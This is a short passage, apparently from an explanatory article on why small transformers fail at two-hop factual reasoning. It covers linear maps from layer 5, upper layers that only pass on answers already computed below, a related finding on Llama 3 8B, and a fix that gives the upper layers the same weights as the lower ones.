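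For a single fact, the lower layers had already computed the answer, and a linear map could predict the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly. The map fitted much less well for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were doing nonlinear computation that a single fact didn't require. The failures occurred because the upper layers had learned from single-fact training to pass on answers already computed below, but not to look up facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found a similar limit in larger models, including Llama 3 8B, which failed to combine two synthetic facts learned in finetuning but could combine one with a fact learned before finetuning.

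When Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, the upper layers could retrieve any fact that the lower layers could, and the model learned to answer the questions it had failed before.
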